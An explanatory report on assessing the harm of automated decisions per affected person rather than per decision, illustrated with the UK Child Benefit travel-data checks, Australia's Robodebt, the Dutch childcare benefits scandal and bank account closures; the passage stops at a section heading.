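# Assessing the Consequences of Automated Decisions per Affected Person

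## Counting errors by decision and by person

Banks, benefit offices, employers and online platforms leave many of their routine decisions about people to software. A program scores a job application, holds back a payment that looks like fraud or marks an account for closure, and often nobody looks at the case unless the person complains. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants by algorithm. Organisations usually rate the risk of such systems by how much harm one decision can do. Assessing consequences per affected person instead means adding up what all the decisions did to one person.

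An automated decision is an outcome that software produces for a person, whether or not a human confirms it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is similarly broad, covering technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, limits the term to decisions with no meaningful human involvement and a legal or similarly significant effect. The broader definition fits the subject better because a clerk who confirms two hundred flags in a morning may change very little for the people flagged.

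An adverse action is a decision that takes something from a person or withholds it, such as suspending a payment, closing an account or banning a user. It is wrongful when the person's true circumstances did not justify it. When the action follows from a flag, statisticians call the mistake a false positive. The distinction between adverse and wrongful matters because some of the best data on repeated refusals come from hiring, where nobody checked whether the refusals were mistakes.

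### How a decision gets its risk rating

Per-decision assessment rates risk by the likely harm of one decision, or by an error rate averaged over all decisions. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for companies that deploy AI agents, which are software that plans and takes actions over several steps. The framework treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and the simplest such function is their product. If a check wrongly stops 0.2% of payments, and each wrongful stop causes the customer, say, $10 worth of trouble, the expected harm of one check is 0.002 × $10, or two cents.

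The estimate of severity then changes with how easily the action can be reversed. IMDA contrasts an agent that books meetings, which it can easily rebook, with one that sends emails to outside parties, which it cannot take back.

The result usually places the system in a risk tier, which determines the safeguards it needs. Canadian departments use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project in one of four levels, each spanning about 25 percentage points. Under the directive, the effects of Level I decisions tend to be "reversible and brief", and those of Level IV decisions "irreversible and perpetual". At the upper levels, a human must make the final decision.

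IMDA's case study of a company called Dayos shows this reasoning on a small scale. Dayos built an AI agent to handle its internal IT requests, and scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The light review of password resets rests on the premise that staff can correct any error without lasting damage.

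At Dayos the tier also sets the level of autonomy, meaning how far a system may act before a human must approve or may intervene. Such scales are old, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the top, observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so developers can require even a very able agent to ask before each step. IMDA has a four-step version that includes payments among its examples. A human may have to approve every payment or only those above a preset amount, or may just audit the agent's work afterwards.

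On both scales, the human is the person using the agent. The customer waiting for the money is usually someone else, whom neither scale includes.

### A million customers

A hypothetical payments company has 1,000,000 customers. Its software runs 50 automated checks a year on each customer, and 0.2% of the checks wrongly stop a payment. That is 50,000,000 checks and 100,000 wrongful stops a year.

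The system looks fairly harmless by the reasoning above, because errors are rare, a stop lasts perhaps a day, and staff can release the money. The company would put the checks in a low tier, let the software act alone, and audit a sample occasionally. The average customer has one stop per decade.

The error rate doesn't show how the 100,000 stops are distributed among customers. They might affect 100,000 different customers once each, or the same 2,000 customers at every one of their 50 checks, and the rate would be 0.2% in both cases.

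Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, make the same point with an example of three companies and ten excellent job candidates. Suppose each company wrongly rejects two of the ten, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers. If each company rejects a different pair, all ten still get at least two offers. Toups and colleagues call the first outcome systemic failure, meaning that every system a person deals with fails that person. They argue that going from no offers to one matters far more to a candidate than going from one to two, but an average error rate gives both the same weight.

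### How the same person gets hit again

Some errors will fall on the same person by chance. If 100,000 stops are scattered at random over a million people, a few thousand people will be stopped twice. Errors are concentrated when they fall on the same people more often than chance and equal exposure would produce. There are four main ways a person can suffer repeated errors or keep losing after a single mistake.

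The simplest cause of repeated errors against one person is a lasting trait that keeps triggering the same rule. A nurse who sends half her wages to her parents abroad every payday exceeds the limit on large foreign transfers twelve times a year. Even if staff release her money promptly each time, the next transfer will be flagged too, because neither the rule nor her reason for sending money has changed. A trait can also become lasting because a company stores it. Pymetrics, the hiring-software vendor whose records Bommasani and colleagues studied, had applicants play short online games, kept the results and reused them for any further application within 330 days, so one poor result could hurt every application an applicant made in that period.

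Switching to another provider helps the nurse only if the other provider works differently, and several organisations may use the same model or data. For example, a man whose name matches a fraudster's in a commercial identity database applies to three banks in one week, and all three turn him down because they subscribe to that database. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) describe the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that systems built from the same parts tend to fail the same people. Their experiments only partly support it. Sharing training data reliably made failures coincide more often, but sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results that depended on how the developers adapted it.

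In the later hiring study, which used data from real applications, 4% of people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance predicts. These recommendations were adverse but not necessarily wrongful, since the study did not test whether pymetrics's games predict good work.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) raise a serious objection to worrying about shared systems at all. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, they point out that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up jobless whether employers share one algorithm or use many. Sharing changes who ends up jobless, but they see no general reason to think it puts any particular social group at greater risk. The argument is hard to dispute for jobs, as long as their number really is fixed, but it does not apply to payments. There is no quota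 of stopped payments, so a bank that wrongly stops the nurse's transfer does not let someone else's through as a result. Shared flaws in payment systems can therefore increase the number of people whom every provider fails.

When a mistaken flag is copied into other records, it can lead to several harmful decisions about the same person. For example, a shop might wrongly report a customer to a shared register for refund fraud, and a year later a phone company and a letting agent might both refuse her because of the entry. Only the shop made a mistake about her; the others relied on its report, and the copies may remain even if the shop corrects its own file. A Dutch court faced this problem when it ruled on SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) reports that the court held that submitting a risk report about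 someone had no legal effect but did significantly affect that person. The court considered that effect, along with the report's entry in risk registers, when judging whether the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life.

In the last route, one adverse action sets off further losses without anyone making another error. If a bank wrongly stops a tenant's rent payment, she is charged a late fee, the fee overdraws her account, and the overdraft causes her car loan application to be rejected. IMDA warns of similar cascades inside an AI system, where an agent generates a made-up inventory figure and later steps order too much or too little. Most of the tenant's cascade happens outside the bank, whose own records show one stopped payment, released the next day. Anyone rating the risk from those records would call it reversible. The stop was reversible, but the late fee and the lost loan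 may not be, and the bank cannot undo either.

These routes combine easily. The nurse's monthly stops may earn her a fraud marker, which other banks then read.

### Repetition, knock-on loss and group disparity

Three different things go by the name of unequal or accumulating harm, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

In the nurse's case, many errors affect the same person. The fix is to change the rule, or at least to stop applying it to her once staff have cleared her a few times.

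The tenant suffered one error with many consequences, and roughly the same happened to Bill Baine, whose case Thomas and Bartolo (2022) describe in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*. When US unemployment offices adopted the identification service ID.me, its software failed to recognise Baine's face. He was supposed to get a video appointment instead, but the displayed waiting time stayed at 2 hours and 47 minutes for weeks. He went months without benefits until a journalist guessed that his internet connection was the problem and suggested a public library in another town. Someone counting initial errors might record one failed identity check. A person able to correct it quickly would have helped Baine.

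Discrimination law and most work on algorithmic fairness address errors concentrated on a social group. Bommasani and colleagues found an example in the pymetrics data. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants. The ratio of these rates is about 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold below which US guidelines invite scrutiny. But when each position was assessed separately, 10.62% showed a disparity against Black applicants large enough to count as adverse impact under those guidelines.

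A group comparison does not show whether the errors fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose half the payments company's customers are men and half are women, and each half suffers 50,000 wrongful stops. The two error rates are equal, so an auditor looking for sex discrimination would find none. Yet all the stops could fall on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, fifty times each. One group may also have twice the error rate of another even though nobody in either is stopped more than once. In the 2022 experiments on shared training data, Bommasani and colleagues measured both patterns and found that the effect on individuals was generally larger than on racial groups.

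Cumulative harm is the combined harm to one person from several decisions and the losses they cause. It includes both the nurse's repeated stops and the tenant's knock-on losses. Group disparity needs to be measured separately.

Pollution is a familiar example of harm that builds up from small events. Thomas and Bartolo complain that Western thinking about harm focuses on an individual, a particular action and a discrete moment, whereas a refinery's separate releases may each do little harm but add up to a good deal. They want to shift attention from individuals to society. Assessing harm by person follows only half of their advice, because it still focuses on the individual but no longer on a discrete moment.

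Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) similarly argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety assessments should cover harm that builds through recurring decisions "without a single clearly harmful event". They also caution that repeated use is a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove harm.

Person-level assessment rates risk by the total harm that one person may suffer from all relevant decisions over a stated period. It matters if safeguards should depend on what happens to a person as well as on what each decision can do. The payments company, for example, must decide whether a customer's seventh wrongful stop of the year should get the same light treatment as the first. The same issue is more serious for benefit checks, bank account closures and platform bans. If errors are spread more or less at random and rarely do anyone much harm, the company's present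 rating is probably good enough, and tracking the errors that affect each customer would add expense and privacy risks for little gain. If errors are concentrated on a couple of thousand people, the figure of two cents a check understates the harm to them.

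## Tracing the harm of benefit-fraud checks

Child Benefit is a weekly payment from the UK government to people raising children. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays it to about 6.9 million families. At 2026-27 rates, a family receives £27.05 for its first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Between August and October 2025, HMRC stopped paying 23,794 claimants because airline records suggested they had left the country. About 60% of them were still entitled to the money.

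The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, which the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, published in June 2026. Readers can use it to trace a flag through most of the steps from the data match to the family's bank account. The last steps are harder to trace because HMRC recorded little about them.

### From a flight record to a stopped payment

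People who move abroad usually lose Child Benefit. According to an HMRC statement in Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks*, the limit is eight weeks abroad, barring exceptional circumstances. But HMRC seldom hears about a move. After it accepts a claim for a newborn, it may have no contact with the family until the child turns 16, so a wrong payment can continue for years.

The Home Office, which runs the UK's borders, holds passenger details that airlines send it before each flight. HMRC arranged to give it claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office matched these against flights and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Because airlines send the details in advance, someone who misses the flight or cancels late still appears to have left. Both departments knew this was the data's main weakness. The Home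 Office told HMRC that it could use the records to start an enquiry but not as proof of where anyone lived.

HMRC ran a pilot on a random sample of 200,000 claimants between March and December 2024, and the Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Staff dropped 79 of these for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died or already being under enquiry. Experienced compliance officers then looked up the rest in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct income tax, and dropped anyone who evidently still had a job in the UK. This employment check removed 527 people, or 12% of the matches, before HMRC contacted them. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found that 61% of them were ineligible and that the other 39% had lost their payments wrongly, despite the employment check.

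HMRC had planned to staff the full rollout with officers who had worked on tax credits, an older benefit, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading PAYE records takes some judgement, because a gap in wages or a company pension can mislead, and HMRC thought the PAYE check too complicated for beginners. At a workshop in May 2025, operational staff, analysts and policy staff moved the check to the end of the enquiry. This meant that claimants with UK jobs would lose their payments before the check could help them. Nobody formally assessed the effects of the change, and no single senior official was in charge of the scheme.

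A second change was accidental. The pilot had looked for absences over the previous 12 months, but the rollout used data going back five years, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, told Parliament that some people had lost the benefit because of a trip they made before their child was born.

HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and gave the claimant a month to reply to its letter. For anyone who had flown to a country in the European Economic Area (EEA), the letter ran to 14 pages and over 70 questions, 27 of them about the claimant's partner. Evidence could include payslips and letters from the child's school and family doctor. HMRC asked the extra questions because some people keep their entitlement abroad under the treaty on Britain's exit from the European Union, and HMRC had found in its pilot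 that the shorter, six-page letter didn't collect enough information to identify them. But it sent the long version to every EEA traveller regardless of nationality, so a British family back from a week in Spain had to fill it in too. HMRC had not tested the form and could not say how many people received it, though it believes most did.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making because staff made each suspension by hand. That may matter in law, but under the broader definition used here, the suspensions were still automated decisions that staff confirmed. By October, staff were confirming them quickly. They opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, the busiest week of the rollout, about a week after problems became apparent.

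### Flying out of Belfast and home through Dublin

The first reports of trouble came from Northern Ireland. A family in Belfast can fly to Italy from a UK airport, fly back to Dublin and drive home across an open border. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* explains that the Home Office has no access to data from Dublin Airport, so its records include the outward flight but not the return. The matching process therefore treats the family as having left and never come back. The Detail, an investigative news site in Belfast, exposed the problem with the Guardian.

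The same gap in the data could affect families elsewhere, since the rollout used only flight data. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes one such family, who had flown from London to France for Easter and returned by ferry.

HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible, according to the final figures its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). In the rest of the UK the share was roughly 59%. HMRC had at first reported only 346 Northern Irish cases, so for several months it did not know how many people were in the group it was treating worst.

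This is a disparity between groups, but it could easily affect the same individuals repeatedly too. A family's nearest convenient airport doesn't change from year to year. If a family comes home through Dublin every summer, each holiday adds another recorded departure with no recorded return.

### What a suspension cost a family

By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 38% of the 23,794 claimants as ineligible. Another 59% were either cleared by staff through an enquiry (8,829 people) or dropped out after a late employment check found their jobs in the PAYE system (5,327). The remaining 3% were unresolved. The National Audit Office counted only the 8,829 when it told the press that "over 8000" eligible claimants had lost payments without warning. HMRC had also stopped payments to the other 5,327, so a count of wrongful adverse actions should include them. By 27 July 2026, according to Marks, about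 14,400 people were eligible, 9,300 (39%) were ineligible and 100 cases remained open.

The missing employment check explains much of this, but less than half. If staff had run it first, the 5,327 would have kept their payments. Nearly half of everyone else was still found eligible, a higher share than in the pilot. HMRC attributes the difference to its decision, after complaints mounted, to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. If so, some of the 14,400 may not qualify.

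The figure of 9,300 is uncertain in the other direction, because HMRC ends the benefit of claimants who don't reply, and some of them may still be eligible. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that, as of January, HMRC deemed 5,600 people who had not answered letters or calls to have left the country. Most probably had, but a letter can also go to an old address or arrive when the claimant is ill. The Detail reports that claimants in the pilot overturned about 14% of the findings of ineligibility on appeal.

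At current rates, a suspension costs a family with two children £44.95 a week, or about £360 over eight weeks. HMRC later repaid the full amount to the families it cleared. Their direct loss was therefore temporary, and its severity depended largely on how long it lasted. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to reinstate a payment, because it had no data on this. It had finished 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. The remaining 7%, about 1,000 families, waited into the new year for a decision on money that HMRC had stopped in October or earlier.

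The data-sharing agreement behind the scheme, HMRC's *Memorandum of Understanding*, classes its benefits as the prevention of losses to the public purse. During the rollout, HMRC monitored the losses it had prevented and the numbers of compliant and non-compliant claims, but it had no target or direct measure for what claimants went through.

The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child* describes the case of Sharna Vincent, from the north-east of England, who cancelled a family holiday in Portugal in October 2023 because a serious illness put her in hospital for eight weeks. Two years later, she received a letter stating that her Child Benefit was stopping because she had left the country, and that HMRC might reclaim some of what it had already paid, which she could not afford. She rang the helpline and explained that she had worked for the same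 company for 30 years, but this did not resolve the matter. An officer with access to her PAYE record could probably have cleared her in minutes, before any letter went out.

The check would not have helped Jessica Paine, a lecturer on the Isle of Wight. She had booked a work trip to Mexico, but her hosts or employer postponed it and she never checked in for the flight. Because she is self-employed, she has no PAYE record for that work. She sent HMRC print-outs of her bank statements and her medical records, and resented having to show them to strangers.

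Neither story includes an eviction or a default. Andrew Snowden, a Conservative MP, warned that even a short suspension could lead to missed rent, debt or reliance on food banks for poorer households. This is plausible, and some families told The Detail of missed payments, but nobody has counted these families. Child Benefit also goes to many comfortable households, for whom a two-month delay would mostly mean paperwork and annoyance. The National Audit Office did not examine individual claims, so its figures can't show how many families were in each position.

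The low numbers of complaints and low compensation that HMRC pointed to are weak evidence of low harm. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, an average of £63. To get compensation, a claimant had to show financial loss or distress, and HMRC acknowledges that payments mostly follow complaints. Someone who had just spent weeks proving where she lived might well not start a second round of correspondence. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the rollout between August 2025 and February 2026, almost one for every claimant it had suspended, although it is unclear how many people rang repeatedly.

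### The small burden that HMRC expected

HMRC had considered the effect on eligible families beforehand. Its equality assessment predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for less than 1% of all recipients. The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* reports that a separate data-protection assessment rated the risk of wrongly flagging families as "remote" and "tolerable", and the severity of the harm as "minimal". Officials did not consult parents. Advice NI, an advice charity that HMRC helps to fund, said afterwards that it would have warned of the risk to people in Northern Ireland.

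The estimate of less than 1% was right. The 14,400 wrongly suspended families are 0.2% of the 6.9 million who receive Child Benefit, the same as the error rate of the imaginary payments company above. They are also 60% of those whose payments HMRC suspended. The 0.2% figure is useful for judging how well the benefit works in general, but anyone deciding whether to stop a payment before asking the claimant a question needs the 60% figure.

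HMRC had a better argument, which was that the alternative, asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time, would burden everybody. If that took each family ten minutes, 6.9 million families would spend 1.15 million hours on it. If, under targeted checks, each of the 14,400 eligible families spent 20 hours on forms, calls and trips to the doctor's surgery, which is surely too high an estimate for most of them, the total would be 288,000 hours. Targeted checks take far less time in total, but these totals leave out lost income, and nobody would lose their income by spending ten minutes reconfirming their eligibility.

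HMRC could have targeted the same people and kept paying them while it made enquiries, instead of checking everyone or suspending payments first.

### Savings and the redesign

The checks did find people who should not have been receiving the benefit. HMRC estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million a year, 2% of what it spends on Child Benefit. Partly for this reason, the government's auditor has repeatedly qualified its opinion on HMRC's accounts, most recently in the year covered by the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026). The pilot's rate of ineligibility was 61%, compared with 50% in HMRC's other Child Benefit checks. HMRC projected from the pilot that the checks would save a gross £366 million over five years and return about £14 for each pound spent, well above the £3 minimum the government normally looks for.

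The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, against an original assumption of £128 million for the first year. In September 2026 Marks said he expected the longer-term savings to be below the £350 million in the 2024 Autumn Budget. Even so, £60 million is over £4,000 for every family that HMRC wrongly suspended. HMRC could have paid each of them £100 automatically for about £1.4 million.

The National Audit Office supported the use of travel data, which it called innovative, and urged HMRC not to be deterred from trying new approaches. But it criticised how HMRC carried out the checks, saying HMRC had suspended more eligible claimants than it needed to and then made it harder for many of them to prove their case.

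HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025 and began again in March 2026 with a different process. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and those who don't reply get another month before a final decision. Staff run the employment check first. The Home Office's data include ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys. HMRC excludes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the trip. Claimants can send their evidence online and no longer need letters from schools or doctors. HMRC initially capped new enquiries at 50 a week and raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April.

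Marks reports that by 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The final share may be higher, because people who can prove their eligibility tend to have their cases closed first. In the first rollout, only 8% of cases closed by the end of November were ineligible.

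Even so, a large fraction of the flags are wrong. The redesign made the match somewhat more accurate, but it changed the consequences of a wrong flag for a family much more. An eligible parent who answers the first letter may now lose an evening but loses no income. Parents who miss the letter can still have their payments suspended, and HMRC expects those suspensions to last up to five weeks before any termination. Sending a letter before suspending payments therefore protects people only if the letter reaches them.

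### Whether the same families were flagged twice

No published figures show whether HMRC has flagged any family twice. The National Audit Office counted enquiries and outcomes, but neither it nor Marks reports how many claimants had faced an earlier enquiry of the same kind.

A family that HMRC cleared in the pilot could have matched again on the same trip, because the pilot covered 2024 and the rollout searched the previous five years. The upfront checks that the National Audit Office lists excluded people already under enquiry, but not people whom staff had previously cleared.

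HMRC seems aware of the problem. To recover some of the lost savings, it is working with the Home Office on proposals that include a longer search period, which would bring more old trips back into the checks. Marks promised "steps to prevent customers being investigated again for this identified risk" but did not describe them. They would require HMRC to store the result of each enquiry against the trip that caused it. HMRC could use the same record to count repeat enquiries, which is necessary to test whether the errors are concentrated.

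The Child Benefit case is therefore good evidence that one flag can harm a family more than an agency predicts. It offers little evidence about the effects of repeated flags, partly because journalists and MPs caught the problem within three months, whereas two older schemes ran for years.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for the Australian government's scheme to claim back welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual income. Software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the person's reported fortnightly earnings. If the two differed, the person had to explain why, often with payslips several years old. If they could not, the government treated the average as their real income and raised a debt against them.

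The method fails for anyone whose income is uneven. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and then claim benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, although she reported every dollar correctly. If she works seasonally, the same will happen the next year, and the scheme could look back over several years at once. Irregular work is therefore a lasting trait that can trigger the error repeatedly, like the trait that kept triggering the rule against the nurse's transfers.

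Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court said when approving a settlement in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Deanna Amato's case shows how one person's losses grew from a faulty average of her income. The department calculated that she owed about A$2,750, including a 10% penalty for not answering letters that went to an old address and never reached her. She found out when the government took her whole tax refund, about A$1,700, towards the debt. Her actual pay records later showed that she owed almost nothing. She sued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful.

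The royal commission into Robodebt heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

The government refunded what it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. The claimants returned to court after the royal commission uncovered evidence of what officials had known about the scheme's legality. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the Federal Court's approval. Divided equally among 433,000 people, that would be about A$1,100 each, which may be generous for someone who repaid a few hundred dollars and got it back but is very little for someone who spent years in debt.

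### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the state pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and the parents pay the rest. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the tax administration applied an all-or-nothing rule under which it could reclaim the entire allowance for the year if parents could not show that they had paid their full share. A family with childcare costs of €12,000 might receive €10,800 and owe €1,200 itself. If it could document paying only €1,000, it had to repay the whole €10,800, which was 54 times the €200 shortfall.

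From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning model to help choose whom to check. The model scored applications for the risk of error, partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. For the people selected, a missing receipt could lead to a five-figure debt under the repayment rule. That rule did not come from the model, and *Unprecedented Injustice*, the 2020 report of a parliamentary inquiry, also blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts.

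The debt could then cover several years, with the judgement about the first year repeated for each additional one. In 2012 Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, received a demand to repay over €100,000 in allowances going back to 2008, Melissa Heikkilä reported in Politico in 2022. In the years that followed, Leysner separated from her children's father, suffered from depression and burnout, and at times could not replace a child's worn-out shoes.

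The tax administration also kept a fraud list, known by its Dutch initials FSV, with signals about some 270,000 people, many of whom had nothing to do with childcare benefits. The Dutch data-protection authority fined the administration €3.7 million over the list in 2022, finding that officials had often wrongly registered people as possible fraudsters. People on the list could face closer checks of later applications or be refused a payment plan. An unproven suspicion could therefore lead to further adverse action and make an existing debt harder to pay off. A parent who could have repaid in small instalments might instead have wages or belongings seized.

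Some of the gravest claims about the harm are hard to settle. The authorities took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care over several years, and many people concluded that the debts had broken up these families. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared the families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had raised the rate of children taken into care. This average can't rule out that debt was decisive in a particular family, but it does mean that a tally of everything that went wrong after a false accusation will include some things that would have happened anyway.

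Since the end of 2020, the Dutch government has offered each recognised victim at least €30,000 and debt relief. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them. Parents whose losses exceed the flat sum must claim the rest separately, which means reconstructing years of letters, debts and lost work for each family. This process was still under way going into 2026, more than a decade after some parents received their first demand.

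## Tracing the harm of bank account closures

Bank account closures are harder to trace than HMRC's suspensions, which an auditor could follow from the flight record to the repayment. A bank may close an account after a report to the authorities that it cannot legally mention to the customer. American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?* explains that neither US banks nor their regulators report how many accounts banks close, or why.

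### From an alert to a closed account

Suppose a bar owner pays $9,000 in cash into his account every Monday. US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and some criminals split their money into smaller deposits to avoid being reported. The bank's transaction-monitoring software compares payments with patterns typical of crime and with the customer's past behaviour, and it raises an alert about the deposits. At many banks, software then scores the alert on details such as the customer's trade and any earlier alerts, so that analysts start with the most suspicious cases.

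An analyst then looks at the account. According to a paper from Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, the analyst may discard the alert, refer it to colleagues who check the customer's background, or report it to the national financial intelligence unit, which passes reports to the police. In the US and UK, such a report is called a suspicious activity report (SAR).

Banks may file a suspicious activity report without closing the account or taking any other action, according to Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026), a legal blog's guide to the US rules. But the bar will keep taking cash, so the reports can accumulate. Under earlier US guidance, banks filed again on continuing activity after 90 days. JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports* explains that banks no longer have to separately review whether the activity has continued, though their normal monitoring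 may still detect it. The US examiners' manual advises banks to decide in advance when repeated reports should make them consider closing an account.

Banks already count suspicions about each person, but not the harm to that person. Five reports about the same legitimate takings look worse than one, even though the last four add no new evidence.

Customers can usually keep using their accounts until an analyst reviews a money-laundering alert, but fraud filters often freeze accounts before any review. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that Wells Fargo had frozen customers' accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as potentially fraudulent. Those customers lost access to all their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. Earlier that year, the CFPB and a second regulator had fined Bank of America $225 million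 over its handling of unemployment benefits, which it paid onto prepaid cards. Its fraud program had automatically frozen accounts based on a few simple flags, and many of the cardholders had just lost their jobs. These orders are good evidence that automated errors harm customers, but they mostly concern freezes, not permanent closures.

### How many alerts are unfounded

Swift's paper estimates that roughly 70% to 95% of alerts are false and that banks turn 2% to 10% of alerts into reports, but it warns that such data are hard to collect. Retail Banker International gives the often-repeated figure of 95%, but only as an estimate. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, got a similar result from a survey of 19 institutions. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or 4% of the alerts.

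A false alert here is one that an analyst examined and did not find suspicious. In the standard process described by PwC (2019), the analyst discounts the alert and does no further work on it. The analyst may be wrong, and nobody checks most of the discounted alerts. Still, a discounted alert does the customer little harm, because his account keeps working and he never hears about it. A 95% error rate is therefore less alarming here than the 60% in HMRC's checks, where staff stopped the payments before asking any questions.

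Police use is a stricter test of the reports. According to Swift's paper, less than 10% of them are of immediate use to police, and at the median bank in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, 4% led to any follow-up from law enforcement. But an unused report may still be correct, because police have limited time and a small suspicious payment may matter only when it turns up in a larger case years later.

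These figures apply to alerts or reports, so none of them is a rate of wrongful adverse actions. A person-level assessment requires knowing how many of the customers who lost their accounts had done nothing wrong, and nobody publishes that number.

### What a bank may tell its customer

US law forbids a bank to reveal a suspicious activity report, or anything that would show one exists, to the person it concerns. The UK has a similar offence of tipping off, which covers disclosures likely to prejudice an investigation and carries up to two years in prison. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued by FinCEN (the US financial intelligence unit) and four banking regulators, justifies the secrecy on the grounds that disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the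 people who file reports.

The same statement makes clear that US banks are allowed to tell customers much more than many do. They may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the payments that worried them. They may also tell a customer that they are closing his account over suspected fraud, even if he could guess from this that a report exists. The bar owner's bank could ask him about his Monday deposits, and he could show it his till receipts. Yet Subject to Inquiry describes banks' communications with customers as "typically minimalist".

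A bank's silence about its reasons makes a mistake hard to correct and can itself cause losses. In 2006 and 2007 HSBC's private bank in London delayed four payments for Jayesh Shah, a businessman with interests in Zimbabwe, because its staff suspected money laundering. It told him only that it was complying with its legal obligations. By Shah's account, a former employee who was waiting for about $7,000 concluded that Shah was under investigation and went to the Zimbabwean authorities, who seized his investments. Shah sued HSBC for more than $300 million, but in 2012 the High Court ruled for the bank, finding that its suspicion had been genuine and that it had not owed him an explanation. Few customers have so much to lose, but a landlord or employer might also take an unexplained delay as a sign that a customer is under investigation.

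Banks have strong reasons to be cautious. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after leaving trillions of dollars of transactions unmonitored. In the UK, a bank employee who fails to report a suspicion can face up to five years in prison. Laundering also has victims, including people whose stolen savings are moved abroad through someone else's account. Explaining a closure in detail could teach the thief which pattern to avoid.

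But a bank loses far more by keeping a launderer than by closing an innocent customer's account. Suppose an account earns the bank $100 a year, and there is a 1% chance that the customer is a launderer, which would cost the bank $50,000 if discovered. The expected cost of keeping him is 0.01 × $50,000, or $500, so the bank saves $400 on average by closing the account, even though he is 99% likely to be innocent. This calculation leaves out the harm to the customer. US law also shields the bank from lawsuits over the report itself.

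### How a suspicion reaches the next bank

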